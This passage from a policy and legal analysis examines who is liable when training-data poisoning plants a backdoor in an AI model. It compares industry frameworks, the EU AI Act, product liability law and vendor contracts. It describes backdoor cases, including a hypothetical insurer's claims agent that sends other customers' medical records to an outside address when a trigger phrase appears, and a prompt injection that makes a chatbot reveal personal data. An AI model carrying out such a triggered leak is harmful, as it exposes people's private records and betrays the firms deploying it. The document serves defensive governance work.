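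Kretschmer and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which developers would escape joint liability only if they had disclosed enough about their inputs. One could extend this to everyone involved, so that an untraceable loss fell on whoever had failed to keep the records needed to trace it. The developer would have to keep its corpus and provenance records, and the chain would have to keep its fine-tuning data and an untouched copy of the base model. Companies would then have a reason to preserve evidence, but not necessarily to run tests that might produce more of it.

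Some faults will stay untraceable even if everyone keeps perfect records. Joint liability, as lawyers usually understand it, at least lets the injured customers claim the full amount from either company without waiting for the fault to be traced, which may never happen. The companies can agree on their shares in advance or argue about them afterwards.

### Data suppliers and hosting platforms

Whoever planted the backdoor deserves most of the blame, but the victims may never identify that person or recover any money. Such attackers can be very patient. Choi's *Tainted Source Code* describes how someone using a pseudonym spent about two years becoming a trusted contributor to XZ Utils, a compression program found on almost every Linux computer, then gained control of the project and added a backdoor in 2024. An unpaid hobbyist happened to notice it before it spread widely.

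Responsibility is harder to assign when a data supplier unknowingly passes on poisoned data. A supplier that sells 10,000 conversations can find out who wrote them, but Common Crawl can't do that for two billion pages. Copyright law offers a partial parallel. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reads a court decision in a case against Anthropic as making the developer, not the intermediaries who compile datasets, responsible for obtaining its data lawfully. But a developer can usually find out whether a book it downloads is pirated. It often can't tell that a dataset is poisoned, so the case is stronger here for making suppliers record how they collected the data and what they checked.

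Hosting platforms may be able to take some precautions at a lower cost than anyone else. Choi argues this for sites that host free software, because one platform can do work that thousands of contributors and users would otherwise have to do. He suggests that platforms could verify contributors' identities, scan for known weaknesses and generate bills of materials, and he says the principle extends to open data and open-weight models. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, proposed in 2020 that Congress make the operators of major open-source repositories liable in the same way as companies that assemble finished products.

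The main difficulty is the large amount of computing needed to scan the weights of every uploaded model. Choi accepts that some duties would be too burdensome for every new software project and suggests applying them once a project becomes important enough. A platform could similarly scan only models with more than a certain number of downloads, which would exclude most models.

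## How industry frameworks divide the duties

Companies usually try to agree on their duties before anything goes wrong, and for AI they have borrowed a scheme from cloud computing. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business is responsible for security "of" the cloud and its customers for security "in" the cloud. If the supermarket chain rents a server for its website, AWS protects the building, the hardware and the software that lets several customers share one machine. The chain updates the server's operating system, configures its firewall and decides who can log in. If the chain rents file storage instead, AWS also runs the operating system, and the chain manages only its data, encryption options and access permissions.

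This division works because each side can inspect and change its own part. It also works because the rented server doesn't determine what the website does, so a faulty checkout page would have the same fault on another company's server.

Neither condition holds for an AI model. The developer's training data largely determines how the assistant behaves, and the chain can't inspect or repair a hosted model. The boundary also moves when an enterprise fine-tunes a developer's model, because the enterprise's data then changes the model itself, whereas files the chain stores with AWS don't alter AWS's hardware.

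The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), the industry group that also published advice on signing models, argues that a simple split of duties between provider and customer doesn't work for models trained on other people's data or for applications built from several vendors' products. After an incident, the model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the team that built the application blames the model.

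### Five layers and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers. The coalition calls the developer a "model provider" and the data supplier a "data provider".

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties listed |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, industry regulation, staff training | The organisation using the system |
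| Information | Data, what agents may access, staff use of unapproved AI tools | The organisation and the model provider |
| Application | The product built around the model, with its tools and data connections | The application's developer and the supplier of the agent software |
| Platform | Computing, running the model, fine-tuning services | The cloud company and the model provider |
| Model provider | Training data, the model's development, its documentation and known weaknesses | The model provider |

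The central principle is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." The same sentence appears elsewhere with "component" in place of "activity". The accountable party answers for the result, while other parties can be responsible for doing the work or can support it.

Three of the layers list two accountable parties. This may be consistent with the rule, since each layer contains many activities, but the list doesn't show which party is accountable for which activity. The rule doesn't hold for the most autonomous agents, where the coalition gives the supplier of the agent software "shared accountability" with the application's developer for how the agent behaves.

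The framework works better on an example from the coalition, in which a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud company is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate, the application's developer for input checks and access controls, and the organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could access.

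### Who answers for training data

The coalition assigns training data governance to the model-provider layer and notes that earlier three-layer schemes didn't address it. Model providers have to check the sources and licences of their data, track it from its raw form to the finished model, and sign the model cryptographically. Customers should ask for evidence including documentation of the training data, adversarial test results and a bill of materials.

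Data suppliers appear in a different layer, the information layer, where they are responsible for checking quality and tracking provenance. But the tables that assign accountability for particular components have no column for them, so a company that sells a poisoned dataset has duties under the framework but no assigned accountability for any component.

The AI Controls Matrix, from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, is a much longer checklist, with 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, model security, has 13 controls. The matrix assigns controls among five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. None of these roles obviously fits a company that only sells data.

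The matrix also has no single owner for poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) address the control on data provenance to all providers, and the control on preventing and detecting poisoned data to "All Actors". The poisoning advice for model providers repeats the shared advice, including an instruction to report unexpected model behaviour "promptly to model provider", which is useful for customers but of little use to model providers themselves.

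The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific about records. It warns that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so those who train on public data must document where it came from and how they obtained it. The government recommends recording at least each page's address and time of capture, so that developers can later check whether a reported attack reached their corpus. After a public consultation, the government also added a role for "Data Custodians", who control data permissions and integrity.

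The large cloud companies offer less guidance on training data. Google Cloud commits to securing its infrastructure and platform, and leaves customers to manage access, secure their applications and watch for incidents. Its division of duties doesn't assign responsibility for checking the content of training data. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* discusses threats to models at some length but focuses on prompt injection and doesn't mention poisoned training data.

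### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

The frameworks disagree most about fine-tuning. The coalition's table for the platform layer makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application's developer responsible for doing it. But an enterprise that runs a model on rented servers has "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". The coalition's examples of such models include Meta's Llama.

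These are partly consistent if the table covers only fine-tuning services, which the coalition counts as part of the platform. But even for those services, another table makes the customer responsible for fine-tuning decisions and for managing training data. The definitions don't resolve the conflict either. The coalition defines a model provider as anyone who trains or tunes models, including those who significantly modify one "for distribution", and an application developer as someone who makes at most light changes, such as rewriting prompts. An enterprise that fine-tunes a model heavily for its own use fits neither description well.

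Under the UK code's simpler rule, anyone "creating or adapting" a model is a Developer. An enterprise that deploys a model in its own systems is a System Operator, and an enterprise can be both. One that fine-tunes a model and deploys it therefore takes on both sets of duties, whether it did the fine-tuning on its own machines or through someone else's service.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard based on the code, keeps these roles and the code's 13 principles almost word for word. It adds a warning that System Operators who change a system can also count as providers under the EU's AI Act.

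Microsoft divides AI into platform, application and usage layers, and says that security duties generally belong to whoever performs the task. For its Copilot products, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including the model. According to a Microsoft e-book, the company shares responsibility for tuning with customers on its Azure AI platform, while customers who build their own models on its servers manage the security of those models. AWS sorts customers' projects into five "scopes" by how much of the model and data they own. Fine-tuning someone else's model is scope 4, and training a model from scratch is scope 5. The AWS scheme helps customers work out how much responsibility they have taken on, but it doesn't fully divide the duties. The coalition noted in May that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI.

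### Who drew the lines

Everyone who wrote these frameworks has some interest in how the duties are divided. The people who wrote, reviewed or oversaw the coalition's framework include employees of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Dell and IBM, which mostly sell AI or the equipment and services behind it. Making customers fully accountable for open-weight models they run themselves is convenient for companies that release such models. But the framework also gives model providers demanding duties on data records and attestation, which one wouldn't expect if the companies had simply protected themselves. The coalition says the framework doesn't necessarily represent its members' views.

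Microsoft's commercial interest is easier to see, because it recommends its own product. It advises organisations to start with ready-made products "like the Copilot model" and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise. That is reasonable advice for the supermarket chain, which has no machine-learning team.

The Cloud Security Alliance runs the registry where companies publish assessments against its matrix, so it gains if the matrix becomes the usual test. The UK government doesn't sell models, but it wanted its code to become a global standard and planned from the start to take it to ETSI. To be widely adopted, the code had to be acceptable to industry, which may help explain why so many of its provisions are recommendations.

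### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on rented servers, using 4,000 example conversations bought from a data supplier. The insurer then builds the model into an agent that handles claims. Whenever a certain phrase appears in a claim, the agent sends other customers' medical records to an outside address. Nobody notices for three weeks. Investigators then find 120 poisoned conversations in the purchased dataset.

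The table shows who would answer for each failed check.

| Failed check | CoSAI framework | AI Controls Matrix | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier didn't find the poisoned conversations before selling them | The supplier has a duty, but the accountability tables omit it | No role clearly fits the supplier | Probably the supplier, as a Data Custodian |
| The insurer didn't screen them before training | The insurer under the rules for rented servers, the base model's developer under the fine-tuning table | The insurer, as one of "All Actors" | The insurer, as a Developer |
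| The base model came without records of its training data | Its developer, although the insurer has "full accountability" for a model it runs itself | Its developer | Its developer for the missing records, the insurer for justifying its choice of model |
| Nobody tested the fine-tuned model properly | The insurer | The insurer, among others | The insurer, as Developer and System Operator |
| The agent could read every customer's records and contact any address | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
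| Nobody spotted the leak in the logs | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |

The frameworks agree on the last two checks, the ones that could have stopped the leak even if nobody knew about the backdoor. The UK code requires both Developers and System Operators to give a system only the permissions it needs. It requires System Operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. An insurer that recorded three weeks of leaks and never looked at the logs could still say it had met every logging requirement.

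The cloud companies' schemes would also leave the insurer responsible. AWS would put the project in scope 4, and Microsoft would expect customers to secure their own models. The server provider would have met its obligations if its infrastructure worked as promised.

The frameworks disagree most clearly on the second check. Read literally, the coalition's fine-tuning table holds the base model's developer responsible for training it didn't run, on data it never saw. The coalition can't have intended this, given what it says about models on rented servers. But if the insurer had used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the table would apply, and the developer would be accountable for training on the insurer's dataset. Under the UK code, the insurer would still be a Developer because it adapted the model. The UK rule is better for checking where the conversations came from, since the insurer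 chose the supplier and can question it. The coalition's rule makes more sense for scanning the finished model, because only the developer has the weights in that arrangement.

Both documents are vague about the testing they require. The UK code calls for a "security assessment process" before release and testing by System Operators before deployment. The coalition asks for testing against "known attack vectors". The insurer could satisfy either requirement with several hundred prompts that never include the trigger.

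The rules on records also have a gap. The UK code requires Developers to document the source of public training data, but only recommends doing so for fine-tuning data. The insurer bought its conversations privately, so only the recommendation applied to them. If the investigators hadn't found the 120 conversations, they might not have been able to tell whether the backdoor came from the dataset or the base model. Neither the coalition nor the UK government says who is accountable in that case.

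The platform where the insurer downloaded the model may have no duties under the UK code. The government says organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope, though other codes on software and governance may cover them.

### Adoption and enforcement

The ETSI standard has the clearest official backing. National standards organisations voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026), and ETSI gave them until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Slovenia had done so by January, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), from Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists the Serbian national version from 31 March. The standard is therefore available in both countries, but these sources don't show whether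 any insurer there follows it.

Evidence for the others is weaker. In the UK consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan and 83% to 90% supported each principle, but respondents could support a principle without having to follow it. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that the AI Controls Matrix won a 2026 industry award, but the award doesn't show that organizations use the matrix. The coalition's framework is only six months old.

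A company can publish its own assessment against the matrix or pay for an outside audit. An audit is better evidence, but even a good result doesn't show that the company has met its legal duties. Bregkou compared the matrix with the EU's AI Act and found that the Act fully covers only 50 of the matrix's 247 controls, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the Act the matrix covers.

Critics can fairly object that these frameworks are not binding. The UK code uses "shall" for its requirements but defines the word as a requirement of a voluntary code. The coalition states that its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves them to law, contracts and company policy. A developer that keeps no record of its training data breaks the framework's rules but faces no penalty under the framework itself.

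Customers can still write the frameworks' duties into their contracts with suppliers. The coalition recommends this, and the UK code requires organisations to investigate outside providers and recommends making sure that they follow the code too. If enough large buyers did so, suppliers could find a voluntary code hard to ignore. The insurer could have used its contract with the data supplier to demand records of who wrote the conversations and the right to inspect them. It had much less leverage over the developer of the base model, which it downloaded on standard terms.

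## What law and contracts require of developers and enterprises

Legislators, mostly in the European Union, have begun to make some of these duties compulsory, but the rules that deal most directly with poisoned data don't apply yet. Suppose the supermarket chain has shops in Ireland and the insurer sells policies in Germany, so that EU law covers both. The table shows where the main rules stood in the first week of December 2026.

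| Rule | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 10, 15 and 25) | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Not yet |
| European Commission guidelines on modified models | Published in July 2025 | No, but the Commission enforces the Act on this basis |
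| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Yes, through those laws |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| California laws on training data (AB 2013) and frontier models (SB 53) | Took effect in January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act on frontier models | Start date of 1 January 2027 | Not yet |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for high-risk systems. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published one standard, on quality management. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU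 AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

### Poisoning and high-risk systems

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A system is a product built around a model, such as an assistant with its instructions and tools. The "provider" of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. An enterprise that builds an assistant on another company's model can therefore be the provider of the system but not of the model.

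High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as sorting job applicants or pricing health insurance. The recipe assistant isn't high-risk. The insurer's claims agent probably isn't either, but it would be if the insurer used it to set health insurance premiums.

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its training data properly. Under the amended text, reproduced in law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this covers how the provider collected the data, where it came from, and how it was labelled or cleaned. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. These requirements are stricter for the insurer's 4,000 purchased conversations than the UK code, which only recommends recording the source of fine-tuning data. But Article 10 is mainly about quality and bias, and a provider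 could record every source accurately and still train on 120 poisoned conversations.

Article 15 requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act defines data poisoning as manipulating the training dataset and model poisoning as manipulating pretrained components used in training. The insurer would have to consider both. It can screen its conversations, but for the base model it would have to rely on the developer's documents and on scans of the weights.

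The words "where appropriate" are open to wide interpretation. The Act doesn't specify a detection rate or a particular scan, and the standards that might do so are mostly unfinished. An insurer that ran Microsoft's scanner would have a better case than one that only asked the model ordinary questions, but neither can know yet what a regulator will accept.

The Act is clearer about what must happen after someone finds the poisoning. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the enterprises that use it. The provider must also keep technical documents for ten years and the logs it controls for at least six months. The insurer could therefore trace a three-week leak some months later, if the logs recorded what the agent sent.

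### When an enterprise becomes a provider

Article 25 can turn an enterprise that only uses a system into its provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the three triggers: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer bought a general office assistant and started using it to price health policies, the third trigger would apply even if the insurer hadn't altered any of the model's parameters.

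The enterprise then takes on all the provider's duties, including those on poisoning. The original provider has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the original provider's terms can therefore leave the enterprise with the duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

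### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires its developer to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build systems on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

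The documentation has to describe where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. The supermarket chain could use this to ask, for example, whether the developer had looked for poisoned comments or only for spam, which is a better question than whether the data was "clean".

The public summary is less useful for security. In the Commission's template, developers list large public datasets by name and, for text they crawled themselves, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. If someone later finds poisoned data in a named dataset, enterprises can see which models may have been trained on it. But a small site such as a cooking blog probably wouldn't appear, and developers don't have to provide hashes or a list of pages.

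Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either kind of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that releasing the weights, architecture and usage information makes a model fairly transparent. They acknowledge that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so these developers still have to publish the summary. An enterprise that downloads an exempt model has no right to the documents that would help it test for poisoning, even though it has the most testing to do.

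Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP). The Act's preamble mostly describes the cybersecurity duty as protection against leaks, theft and unauthorised access. An attacker can plant a backdoor through a poisoned web page without any of these, so the duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks is probably more relevant to backdoors.

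### The one-third threshold

Fine-tuning could make the chain the provider of a new general-purpose model, but the Commission considers it one only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is

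6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Suppose the chain fine-tunes the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with three passes over 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That is 30 million tokens, compared with 5.93 trillion in the pretraining mix.

| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 6 × 32 billion × 5.93 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of that | | 3.8 × 10²³ |
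| The chain's fine-tuning | 6 × 32 billion × 30 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning used about 0.0005% of the original compute. To reach the threshold, the chain would have to train on almost 2 trillion tokens, about 66,000 times as many as it used. The number of parameters makes no difference because it appears in both calculations.

Some developers don't disclose their training compute. If the chain can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed figure of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The chain's fine-tuning uses less than 1/5,000 of the lower figure. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that companies that fine-tune become providers only in exceptional cases.

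The chain therefore doesn't have to document its 10,000 conversations under Article 53 or publish a summary of them. Even if it were above the threshold, its documents would only have to cover the modification. Because the recipe assistant isn't high-risk, Article 10 won't apply to it in 2027. The Act's data rules won't require the chain to record who wrote the conversations.

Compute is a reasonable measure of how much a model's general abilities may have changed, but it doesn't measure security well. Boisvert and colleagues used only about 100 examples to plant a backdoor in a customer-service agent. The Commission didn't design the threshold for this risk, so an enterprise can't take a result below it as evidence that fine-tuning is harmless.

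The threshold is also only "indicative", and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. When a model is fine-tuned through a developer's service, the Commission says control over the weights may help determine who modified it. The developer might therefore count as the modifier even though the chain supplied all the examples.

### Product liability

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't establish who must compensate a customer. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers some claims for compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

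Under the new directive, software is a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An attacker's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

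The directive wouldn't help the 5,000 customers whose addresses leaked. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. A leak exposes data without destroying it, and the preamble excludes claims based on a privacy breach alone. Those customers would have to rely on other laws, mainly the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Under the GDPR, the chain would normally be the first company held responsible because it decided how to use their data.

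Suppose instead that poisoned training data makes the assistant call a recipe with almond flour nut-free, and a customer has a severe allergic reaction. The directive could apply because she was injured. The chain offered the assistant under its own name, which makes it a manufacturer even if it never altered the model. The base model's developer could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either.

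The chain might argue that it gave her bad information, not a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't defective just because it had printed harmful advice about putting grated horseradish on the skin. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such. Courts will have to decide whether this reasoning covers AI assistants, but an assistant is software designed to produce answers, so a backdoor that corrupts those answers looks much more like a product defect than a misprint does.

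Fine-tuning can also make a company liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the model and the company then supplies it. Where product safety law sets no test for substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and must also create or increase a hazard. This test has no compute threshold, so three hours of fine-tuning that turned a general chatbot into a medical adviser could qualify.

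A company that modified a product escapes liability if it shows that the defect was in a part it didn't affect. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new seats and faulty brakes. It is much harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning may slightly change every parameter, including those that produce a backdoor from pretraining. The company's best evidence would be an unmodified copy of the base model that gave the same wrong answer.

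The customer can't inspect the model, so the directive helps her with proof in three ways:

1. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If a company doesn't disclose it, or broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

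The companies can rebut these presumptions, which is easier for a developer that kept its corpus and test results.

The defence most likely to matter exempts a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. A developer would point out that no existing scan can show that a model is free of backdoors. The customer would reply that the test depends on the best available knowledge, not on what this developer tried, and that a search of the corpus might have found the documents. The developer would have a strong argument if the attack was like *Phantom Transfer*, which fully informed filters missed, but not if the backdoor was crude and an available scanner could detect it.

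The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is still liable for the product, and if the model came from a hobbyist, that company could be the only one the customer can sue.

### The White House accord and American liability law

The United States relies much more on promises and lawsuits. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed in December.

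| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping its promises |

All of these are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the five items mentions training data, although an auditor could choose to examine it. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, an enterprise can't sue a developer merely for missing a deadline.

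Senior administration officials argue that existing liability law will work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this law is unsettled. There are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be. Both the developer and the user also shape what an agent does. A lawsuit over a poisoned model would also require showing where the poison came from. Courts would have to apply general negligence and product liability rules, which vary by state.

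The government has also sent companies mixed signals about incidents. On 9 October its AI task force told them to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it wouldn't tolerate delay. By mid-November the government was encouraging regulators not to punish AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks, according to LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says this relief is for companies that report critical incidents. It could encourage a developer to disclose a backdoor it has found, but a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't normally stop an injured customer from suing.

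### State laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. As in the EU, the developer doesn't have to publish hashes or test the data for poisoning.

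Under the Californian law, anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use counts as a developer, and fine-tuning can be a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works. If the supermarket chain offered its fine-tuned assistant to shoppers in California, it might have to describe the 10,000 conversations that it can ignore under the EU's rules for models. The Californian rule is better for tracing poisoned data, but it would apply only to assistants for the public, so the insurer's internal claims agent would probably fall outside it.

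SB 53, also from California, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. These laws would help the public learn about a catastrophe, but a backdoor that leaked 5,000 addresses would probably fall well short of their definitions of a critical incident.

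### What the contracts promise

None of these laws fully settles how companies in the chain and their suppliers should divide a loss. The Product Liability Directive, for example, gives rights to injured people, not to companies. Contracts settle most of what is left open, and the developer usually writes them. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard 2025 business terms with Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

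| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security promise | A security programme for its service and customers' data | Safeguards for customers' data | None |
| Promise about the product | The service will broadly match its documentation | None, supplied "as is" | None, supplied "as is" |
| Usual limit on what the developer pays | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | Nothing, as far as the law allows |
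| Indemnity (a promise to cover claims by others) | The developer covers claims that its service or training data infringes intellectual property | The developer covers similar claims | The user covers claims against Meta that arise from its use of the model |

Both companies will defend a customer if an author claims that the training data infringed copyright, but neither makes a similar promise if the data was poisoned. The difference is understandable, because a developer can estimate the cost of copyright claims and settle them centrally, while the cost of a backdoor depends on what each customer connected to the model. But it leaves the customer with a risk that only the developer could have checked the corpus for.

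The security promises are mainly about keeping intruders away from the service and the data that customers send to it. A developer could keep every such promise while running a model that learned a backdoor from a web page. A customer of OpenAI might argue that a poisoned model doesn't match its documentation, but this would only work if the documentation described the behaviour that failed.

Suppose the chain pays a developer €50,000 a year, and the leak costs it €2 million in compensation, legal fees and letters to customers. Under the usual limit, it could recover at most €50,000, or 2.5% of its loss, and possibly less because the terms also exclude many indirect losses. OpenAI's limit has exceptions, including one for gross negligence, which the chain would have to prove. With Llama, the chain would normally recover nothing, and it might also have to pay Meta's costs if a customer sued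 Meta over the chain's assistant. Qwen 3's licence, Apache 2.0, also excludes warranties and most liability, but it doesn't require an ordinary user to cover the developer's costs.

These limits bind only the companies that agreed to them. The Product Liability Directive doesn't allow a company to exclude or cap what it owes an injured person, so the customer with the nut allergy could claim in full from the chain or the developer. If the chain pays her, it may be able to recover part of the money from the developer, but the contract could restrict how much. A cap on the developer's responsibility can therefore transfer that responsibility to the chain.

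A large enterprise can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap for security failures. It could also ask for test results for each new version, prompt notice of any backdoor, and access to an earlier version while the developer makes repairs. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers must give. The provision lists tools, services, components and processes but doesn't mention datasets, so an enterprise that buys training data should write its own terms.

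Besides records and inspection rights, the insurer could have asked the supplier of its 4,000 conversations to indemnify it against losses from poisoned examples. But a small supplier may be unable to pay for a leak of medical records, so the insurer should also have asked whether the supplier had insurance that covered poisoned data.
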